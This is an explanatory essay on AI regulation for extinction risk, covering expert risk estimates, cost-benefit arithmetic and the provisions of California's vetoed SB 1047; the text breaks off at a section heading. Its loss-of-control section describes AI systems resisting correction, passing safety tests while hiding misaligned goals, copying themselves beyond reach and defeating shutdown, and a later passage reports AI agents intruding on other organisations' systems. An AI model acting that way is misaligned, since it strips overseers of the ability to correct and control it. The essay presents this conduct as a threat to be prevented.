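# Designing AI regulation that matches an existential risk and can still become law

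## What a law must do to match a risk of extinction, and what it must do to pass

An existential risk, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2023 hundreds of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and several heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that listed advanced AI alongside these risks and said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Governments in the United States and Europe have since passed laws on the most capable AI systems, but most of these are mild. They require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and leave them largely free to build what they like. Legislators have also drafted much stricter bills, but most have failed or stalled. A law has to be strong enough to prevent a catastrophe and acceptable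 enough to pass, but the features that make it stronger usually make it harder to pass.

The laws mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Legislators usually identify these by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26.

### How AI could cause extinction

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad routes that worry experts: people turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or they lose control of it.

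The usual example of a weapon is an engineered pandemic. Only a fairly small number of specialists can design a dangerous pathogen, produce it and fix what goes wrong in the laboratory, and few of them want to kill anyone. A model with the same knowledge could help many more people do this. Pathogens also copy themselves, so a small group could do damage far out of proportion to its size. It is uncertain whether any pandemic could kill everyone, but part of the worry is that several at once, or one followed by the collapse of food and power supplies, would leave too few survivors to recover.

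Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' wishes in ways that people can no longer stop or correct. Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that look good or pass a test, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training can therefore produce goals that differ from the intended ones but lead to the same test results. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it stays switched on and has more money, computers and influence, so a capable system with the wrong goal would tend to resist correction. Developers would probably detect and stop a weak system of this kind, but they might not manage it with a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It could pass its safety tests, copy itself to machines outside their reach and defeat attempts to shut it down. It could then cause human extinction without malice,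 much as people have wiped out other species by taking over their land.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems with less and less human work, would leave less time to notice the problem. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but that frontier models are now good enough at programming, mathematics and long tasks to make it plausible, and that companies are starting to pursue it.

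Every step of this argument is open to dispute. Scribner reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-mandated scientific assessment, concluded that the systems of early 2026 could not cause a loss of control. They would need to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Later that year, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems, and many people took this as a sign of movement in that direction. In *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is superintelligence approaching?"), the AI critics Gebru and Bender instead attribute the intrusions to poor security and argue that talk of "rogue models" shifts the blame from companies to their products.

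### What experts estimate

The best-known survey, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 AI researchers, asked in one version of its question how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority with very high estimates pulls the mean up. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction on other subjects, give estimates about ten times lower than specialists do. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, but Kauk thinks they mostly repeat what people have written.

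Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, at above 95%, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety at above 80%, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, who like Bengio won the Turing Award, calls such a disaster "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Scribner. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance at above 10% that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years, according to a BBC report cited in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite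 safety risk*.

These numbers deserve limited trust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers one is "just making a wild guess". Scribner points out that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. The audience at a public event on the topic at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% to nearly the same question that researchers had answered with 16.2%. The word "catastrophic" can also cover events much smaller than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 categories of AI risk, but their examples of such harm started at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which a single severe hurricane can cause.

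A legislator can fairly conclude that a large part of the field puts the risk at several percent or more, and that nobody has a method for settling the matter. Many researchers also want governments or companies to act on the risk. In a survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of respondents favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Legislators would need a separate calculation to decide how much cost a risk of this size would justify.

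### Why learning from accidents fails here

Most safety regulation is written after people have been harmed. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year with a law that made companies show a drug was safe before selling it. Aviation, shipping and building codes also grew largely in response to disasters. Courts also make those responsible pay their victims, and the prospect of paying makes companies more careful.

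Neither mechanism works for extinction, because no one would be left to write a better rule or to sue. Liability weakens well before that point, because a company can lose no more than it owns. A firm worth $1 trillion would lose the same amount in a $1 trillion disaster as in a $100 trillion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof".

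Governments could still learn from smaller accidents. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could move governments to act, and some people would rather wait for one than regulate on speculation. Leicht (2024) argues carefully for this view in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, but concedes that it is less persuasive if AI abilities jump suddenly and no big warning comes first. Waiting may work worst for loss of control, since a system able to hide its aims during testing could produce few small failures before a large one. A law meant to prevent extinction therefore has to rest on forecasts and partial evidence, and it is much harder to get a legislature to act on those than to respond to a disaster everyone has seen.

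### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long people with the relevant skills typically take. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

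Over the two years of a US Congress, horizons would grow about elevenfold at the older rate and about a hundredfold at the newer one. Starting from 27 hours, a hundredfold increase would mean tasks that take a person more than a year of full-time work. Legislators would hear evidence about systems far weaker than those on sale when the law takes effect, and a threshold or test written into the text could be obsolete by then. Rapid progress also leaves less time between a warning shot and the disaster it warns of. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks there may be very little time left. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, at some point in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

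There are reasons to discount the curve somewhat. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Models are also weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the companies' own data on tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Naam calculates that estimates built on METR's work are 33 times the real horizon inside OpenAI, and that the gap is widening. If Naam is right, legislatures have more time than the chart suggests,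 though how much more is hard to say.

### The available measures, from mildest to strictest

- Publication duties make developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A transparency law does this and sets no limit on what they may build.
- Audits bring in outsiders to check whether a developer keeps to its plan.
- Liability makes a developer pay for harm that its models cause.
- Licensing forbids anyone to train or release a model without prior government approval.
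- A pause temporarily halts the training of more capable models, in one country or in many.
- A ban forbids a kind of system, such as superintelligence, with no fixed end.
- A treaty binds several states to common limits. It depends on verification, meaning ways for the parties to check that the others are keeping it.

The order is approximate. A licensing office that approves everything restrains companies less than a court that awards enormous damages, and a treaty could in principle contain any of the other measures. But objections grow as the measures get stricter. On a panel in November 2026, Hendrycks called for a pause, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Opponents of licensing worry instead that the paperwork is affordable for large companies but not for their future competitors.

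Five questions help to compare one law or proposal with another on the risk itself.

1. Does it act before the dangerous system exists? A duty that begins when a model goes on sale comes too late if the model can do its damage from inside the laboratory.
2. Can it stop a model? Some official or court needs the power to order a halt, on evidence that is likely to be available in time.
3. Whom does it bind? A threshold that spares small companies may also spare a small company with a dangerous model, and many laws exempt the military.
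4. Can officials tighten it without a new law? With horizons doubling several times a year, a fixed text ages quickly.
5. Does it reach other countries? *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that avoiding extinction would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments, since a halt in one country leaves the others free to continue.

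### What it takes to pass

To become law, a bill must pass every veto point, meaning every place where one person or body can kill it. A US federal bill usually must clear committees in both chambers, win the votes of 60 of 100 senators and get the president's signature. In September 2026 President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

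Strict AI rules also attract organised opposition. Their costs fall on a few rich companies that know what they stand to lose, while everybody gets a somewhat lower chance of disaster, which hardly anyone lobbies for. Leicht observes that the costs arrive at once, while a law against a future danger doesn't visibly improve anyone's life in the near term. Concessions may not help much, since many critics of a California safety bill kept opposing it after its sponsors softened it. Leicht also warns that advocates who describe dangers too vividly and too early lose credibility for later, better-founded warnings.

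Public concern can outweigh a lobby, but only if voters care enough about the subject to choose candidates by it. Polls that find majorities worried about AI do not measure whether people would vote on the issue. Regulation can also be undone after it is adopted. A later president can revoke an executive order, as Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's order on AI safety. Courts can strike down a law, and Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption.

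*Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, a 2023 paper from the think tank CSIS, was more hopeful about the politics. It argued that legislators should start with extinction because both American parties took it seriously and would agree less on anything else. As a comparison, it cited the $150 million a year that NASA spends on tracking asteroids. The comparison is weaker than it looks because no industry makes money from asteroids. The Senate effort that CSIS had in mind did not produce a law.

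Two ideas from political science help explain when a law's odds of passing change. The Overton window, named after Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, is the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without being dismissed as extreme. Events and campaigners can both move it. A group that demands a total ban may make licensing look moderate, or it may discredit everyone who worries about AI. Researchers on social movements call either result a radical flank effect.

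For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on US health and transport policy. He concluded that three things develop more or less separately: the problems that officials are paying attention to, the proposals that specialists have been refining, and political conditions, including the public mood and who holds office. A policy window opens when a crisis or an election makes change possible. It often closes within months, as attention moves on or officials feel they have done enough. Major change tends to come when someone who has been pushing a proposal for years presents it as a solution to a current problem while the politics are favourable. There is rarely time to work out a new proposal after the window has opened.

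The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 opened such a window for AI. Officials were suddenly interested, but in 2023 CSIS noted "a dearth of mature ideas for limiting extinction risk". At the end of 2024, Leicht judged that the window had been too small for what advocates had tried to pass, and thought they would have done better to build up government institutes with technical expertise and leave binding rules for later. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes another chance in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic over safety and dozens of politicians in several countries called for new rules. By then advocates had the drafts they had lacked in 2023, including the text of a treaty.

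## How much cost a risk of extinction justifies

US agencies have a standard way to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. Executive orders since the Reagan administration have required them to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, usually in dollars, and courts have struck down some rules because agencies paid too little attention to the result. Economists and philosophers have tried applying the same method to extinction to estimate how much an AI policy could cost and still be worth having.

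### The formula and a worked example

The benefit of a policy in dollars is:

benefit = fall in the probability of extinction × population × value of a statistical life

If the chance of extinction is 5% without the policy and 4.9% with it, the fall in probability is 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying this fall by the population gives the number of deaths that the policy prevents on average, although either everyone would die or nobody would.

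The value of a statistical life converts those deaths into a dollar amount. Economists infer it from the money people trade for small changes in their own safety, such as the extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. In an example from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying that year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million and expect one fewer death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. This figure is not the price of any particular person's life.

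A policy breaks even when its benefit equals its cost, so:

break-even fall in probability = cost ÷ (population × value of a statistical life)

*HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's central value of a statistical life for 2026 as $14.1 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives almost the same number, $14.2 million. At $14.1 million per life, the total for the roughly 340 million people in the United States is about $4,800 trillion. A policy with a one-off cost of $310 billion, about 1% of US gross domestic product (GDP), therefore breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by 0.0065 percentage points, or 1 in 15,500. That cost is about $910 per American. At $13 million per life, close to the transport department's value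 for 2023, the threshold would be 0.007 points.

This threshold is far below the risks that experts report. AI researchers' median answer of 5% is more than 750 times as large, so to meet it the policy would only have to remove a little over a thousandth of that risk.

The threshold rises in proportion to the cost and falls as the value of a life rises. The table shows the threshold in percentage points for the health department's low, central and high values of a life.

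| One-off cost | $6.6 million per life | $14.1 million per life | $21.5 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.00045 | 0.00021 | 0.00014 |
| $310 billion | 0.014 | 0.0065 | 0.0042 |
| $3.1 trillion | 0.14 | 0.065 | 0.042 |
| $31 trillion (about a year's GDP) | 1.4 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

Agencies also give future benefits less weight than present ones. If the country pays now to avoid a catastrophe ten years away, a discount rate of 7% a year nearly doubles the threshold in the example, to 0.013 points. Counting everyone in the world at the American value would make the threshold about 24 times lower, and counting future generations would lower it much further.

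The formula works only for small changes in risk. For a cut of 10 percentage points, it gives a value of $1.4 million per American, which hardly anyone could pay. As the bill grows, people have to give up more important things, so they will pay less for each further reduction of the same size.

### Catastrophe prevention on ordinary terms

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that this ordinary kind of analysis already justifies far more prevention than governments undertake. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they estimate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

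They then estimate the cost of a set of measures, including vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. Together these would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and they expect them to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. Their assumptions are deliberately unfavourable: a life is worth only $7 million, all the costs come first, all the benefits come ten years later, and the discount rate is 7%. The benefit is still $646 billion, about four-fifths of which goes to Americans alive today. On the assumptions they find more reasonable, including a 0.5-point cut in the risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

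The arithmetic is sound, but the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is based on judgement rather than measurement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. That seems plausible for such a broad programme.

Some of Shulman and Thornley's allies are longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future and often say that extinction would be uniquely terrible because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that a government acting on this premise would have to impose extreme costs on living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not tolerate for long. They want longtermists to commit to policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, plus any that citizens will pay for out of moral concern.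 For example, if Americans would give an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors might rebuild civilisation.

They think this would achieve nearly as much as a policy with no such limit, because the best measures are cheap and later ones add less. Suppose engineered pathogens pose a 1% risk, and that safer laboratories and better monitoring would each halve it. The first measure adopted would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but the second would reduce it by only another 0.25.

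None of this is an argument for strict AI laws. At most $10 billion of the $400 billion goes to AI, for research on safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley list very cautious regulation of technology among the burdens that a longtermist government might impose, because it could deprive people of cures and better products. An advocate of licensing or a pause could use their method but would need new estimates of the cost and the reduction in risk.

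### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models the trade-off between getting richer and staying alive to ask when rapid AI progress should continue and when it should stop. In one version of the model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone.

How much cost a risk of extinction justifies depends mostly on how much people gain from more money once they are already rich. One common assumption, logarithmic utility, is that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. Jones found that people with such preferences could rationally accept a 1-in-3 chance of extinction in return for very large gains in consumption. If each doubling instead adds only half as much well-being as the one before, well-being approaches a ceiling. People should then accept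 far less risk, even if growth were explosive, because the extra money would add little to their well-being.

Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates, because people are then trading some safety from one cause of death for safety from others. Tom Houlden, in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, adds that the economy would also grow without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. Houlden's version also lets society pause deployment to work on safety.

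A second paper assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a typical American with income y chooses how much of it, x, to give up for safety so as to maximise:

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is the well-being that the remaining income buys, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as spending rises. V is the value of the person's later life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. In the main scenario, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The scenario gives no weight to future generations.

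Jones calculates that the best level of spending in this scenario is 15.8% of GDP a year. If the risk is half as large, the best level falls to 8.3%, and giving some weight to future people raises it to 29.5%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, typically because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones concluded more modestly that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

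The higher percentages look too large for the model's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, yet Jones values removing all the removable risk at 0.6 years of GDP. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. Under the simple formula above, the first $310 billion in Jones's main scenario would lower the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points, roughly half the reduction needed to break even. Shulman and Thornley expect more than 20 times as much risk reduction for the same money. Neither estimate comes from data on what safety spending achieves, and the case for spending depends heavily on which is closer to the truth.

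### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use extinction probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they start from political legitimacy. They argue that a state must justify limiting people's freedom, and that a probability can serve as a justification only if somebody can explain where it came from.

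Estimates of the risk of extinction by AI rest only on forecasters' judgement. Insurers can count past car accidents among similar drivers, and astronomers can work out the odds of a huge asteroid strike from the frequency of small ones and some physics, but extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, and few changed their minds.

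A forecaster's good track record is little evidence that their estimate of extinction risk is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good but never gives an event a probability below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart reliably. The second forecaster could therefore exaggerate a tiny extinction risk many times over without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates run high because people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. They think governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates, and should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

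Nobody can show that 5% is a better estimate than 1%, but a break-even test only requires judging whether a policy's effect is larger than some threshold. For a cheap policy, that threshold may be far below either number. Leaving an uncertain benefit out of the calculation doesn't avoid the problem, since it amounts to setting the benefit at zero. The EPA did this with some health effects of air pollution in January 2026, citing uncertainty about their dollar value, according to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026).

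Narayanan and Kapoor also think restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can estimate such risks, as one reader commented under their essay. Their argument about legitimacy is stronger. People who think the danger is imaginary have a serious complaint if a law closes their business, but a much weaker one if it requires a large company to publish a safety plan.

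When officials cannot assign probabilities to outcomes, they could follow the maximin rule and choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw the review of federal regulations under President Obama, rejects this rule for most regulation in *Maximin* (2020), because officials would spend heavily on remote dangers at the expense of everything else. He finds it more attractive when the worst case is catastrophic and its probability is truly unknown, provided that avoiding it does not cost too much or sacrifice very large gains.

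Extinction is catastrophic, and its probability may well be unknown in Sunstein's sense, so whether the rule applies depends on the measure. Making companies report dangerous incidents costs little, so officials could use the rule to defend it without settling on a probability. A worldwide halt is much harder to defend this way. Sunstein warns that a new technology can also have a small or unknown chance of extraordinary benefits, which a rule that looks only at the worst case ignores.

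### Lives lost by waiting

If AI would have saved lives, a law that delays it leads to deaths as well as lost money. About 3 million Americans die each year. If a pause delayed by one year medical advances that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, 30,000 more people would die, a loss of about $420 billion at the official value per life. If the pause also cost $310 billion in lost output, counting these deaths would raise the fall in extinction risk needed for the pause to break even from 0.0065 to 0.015 percentage points.

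In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, compares developing it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary mortality, which superintelligence might cure. If it could prevent nearly all deaths, almost 0.9% of the US population would die avoidably in each year of delay. A one-year pause would then have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.9 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. That is over a hundred times the threshold in the first example.

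In Bostrom's simplest model, launching a superintelligence raises people's average life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97%, provided the survivors would live more than 33 times as long as people otherwise expect to. Bostrom does not conclude that such a gamble would be acceptable, since the model leaves out a great deal. His fuller models include safety research, which makes some waiting worthwhile. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop highly capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

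These results count only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom says in the introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an overall judgement would also have to consider other factors, and that the paper sets aside the aim of minimising existential risk. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written on AI risk for years, reads the paper as a case for rushing ahead and calls that position "abhorrent".

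Even if we count only people alive today, the loss from delaying AI depends on which systems a law delays. Less general systems might find some of the same cures without being able to escape human control. A ban on superintelligence that still allows medical AI would cause fewer deaths by delaying cures than a halt to all large training runs. Bostrom's plan also depends on someone having the power to impose the pause at the right moment, since companies racing one another might not stop voluntarily.

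### What a policy would change

How much a policy is worth depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction, although debates about strict rules often focus on how likely extinction is. Even a 20% risk is no reason to pass a law that would not reduce it. Halving a 0.1% risk would justify a cost of up to $2.4 trillion at the official US figures.

Surveys rarely ask how much a particular law would change the risk, and it is not clear what baseline that change should be measured against. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies already work on making AI controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. Nobody expects a world without any safety work, so the useful baseline for a new law is the risk that would remain after the work companies would do anyway.

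A policy can also raise the risk. If one country pauses AI development, its most careful developers may lose their lead to less careful ones elsewhere. Suppose a national pause has a 10% chance of lowering the risk by 0.2 percentage points and a 5% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.01 percentage points, enough to justify a cost of about $480 billion. If the two chances are equal, the expected reduction is zero and the pause justifies no cost, however high the initial risk.

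Campaigners also have to consider a proposal's chance of becoming law. A treaty that would cut the risk by 2 percentage points but has a 1% chance of adoption reduces the risk by 0.02 points in expectation. So does a modest law that would cut it by 0.04 points and has an even chance of passing. Advocates can reasonably prefer the treaty if their efforts make its adoption much more likely, or if passing the modest law would use up legislators' willingness to act.

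### Preparing to act later

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose responding to this uncertainty by preparing for strict regulation without adopting it yet. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody knows what form its risks and benefits will take. They also think some government oversight is inevitable and that building the capacity for it takes years.

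Governments should therefore start now by hiring technical experts, testing frontier models and helping companies protect their systems from theft. Laws should require developers to report on their models and submit to audits, and should bar them from punishing whistleblowers. Regulators should decide which models the rules cover, instead of having the definition fixed in law, so that it can keep up with the technology. Taxpayers would pay most of the cost, and AI companies would pay little.

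Spending to reduce the risk of extinction easily passes the break-even test, because a $10 billion programme needs to lower that risk by only 0.0002 percentage points, or 1 in 480,000. Winter and Bullock would spend an almost unlimited amount, arguing that a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. That doesn't follow, because a positive effect could be very small.

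They reject a treaty against frontier development and a moratorium on data centers as bad policy, and think neither has a realistic chance of becoming law soon. They argue that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the long-run danger, since authoritarian states would continue their research. Powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. But they think their own measures deserve support even from people who want stricter rules, because better-informed officials would be useful under almost any later policy.

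The proposal does less to give the government power to act, so an agency could discover that a model is dangerous and have no legal way to stop it. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them against its opponents or to entrench itself. That fear is reasonable, but without such powers officials might have to wait for Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023. Waiting also fails if people lose control of an AI without a clear warning.

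One of their suggestions, a conditional rule, could partly solve this. Legislators can pass the rule now and have it take effect only if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. It would cost companies little until then, and officials would not need a new law in an emergency. Legislators would still have to agree on the trigger in advance, and the companies that expect to reach it first would have a strong incentive to lobby for a high threshold.

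## California's vetoed safety bill and the weaker state laws that passed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against mass casualties and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such casualties. Both houses of the California legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted milder laws that reuse many of its provisions but leave out the ban on dangerous releases.

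### How SB 1047 would have worked

The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the computing cost more than $100 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), nobody knew of a model that large in June 2024. A company that further trained someone else's covered model would have become responsible for the result only if it spent more than $10 million on the computing.

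From 2027 a state agency would have updated the threshold for training operations every year, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum for training cost. The fixed minimum was a weakness because computing gets cheaper. A training run that costs $100 million one year may cost half as much a few years later, and a model trained at that lower cost would fall outside the law.

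The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to guard against "critical harm", defined mainly as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. This last category covered some forms of loss of control.

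Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities, including ones that other people might add later, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted version and show the attorney general the full text on request.

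Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, put safeguards in place, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk remained. The same rules would have applied before a company used the model itself for anything except training and testing it, so they would have covered a model kept in-house to write code or do research. Covering in-house use matters if the danger comes from recursive self-improvement.

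Most of these duties called for reasonable care, the usual standard in American negligence law, under which a court asks what a reasonable company would have done in the same situation. Under SB 1047, judges would have considered how good a company's protocol was, whether the company followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of other developers of similarly powerful models. That comparison would have put pressure on a company with a weaker protocol than its rivals had. But if every company took too few precautions, matching the others would have been a partial defence.

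A full shutdown meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model that the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Companies that rent out large computing clusters also had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and had to be able to cut them off. The smallest cluster the bill covered could carry out 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full theoretical speed.

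The vetoed bill would have required outside auditors to check each developer's compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a failure of its controls. They also could not have punished employees who told the state about dangers.

The attorney general could have sued for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also have asked for an injunction, a court order to take an action or stop one. This would have been the state's only way to halt a model, and it would have worked only if officials learned of the danger in time and could prove it to a judge.

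### What the August amendments removed

The version the Assembly committee considered in June was stricter. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited auditors. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from one of them before using or releasing a covered model. The committee nonetheless denied that the bill created a licensing regime.

Wiener weakened the bill in August to meet objections from industry and academics. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists the changes on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations. The main concessions were these:

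- The Frontier Model Division disappeared, and an existing agency took over its most important tasks.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risks, where earlier drafts had demanded "reasonable assurance" that there were none.
- The state could collect civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- Executives no longer faced charges of perjury for false statements about compliance.
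- The text no longer named shutdown or deletion of a model among the orders a court could give.
- Developers had to specify their tests before release, and no longer before training.

A few changes made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish their protocols and audit reports, and the state could write binding rules for auditors.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* calls the limit on penalties, which Anthropic had requested, the most significant amendment. Brookings and KQED both describe it as ending lawsuits over careless practices before a disaster. The final text was a little stronger than that, because it allowed injunctions before a disaster. But Calvin notes that California courts already grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. If the attorney general had found a company ignoring its own protocol but posing no immediate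 danger, the state could probably have done little. Fining a company after a disaster is also a poor way to prevent extinction, for the same reasons that liability is.

### Supporters and opponents

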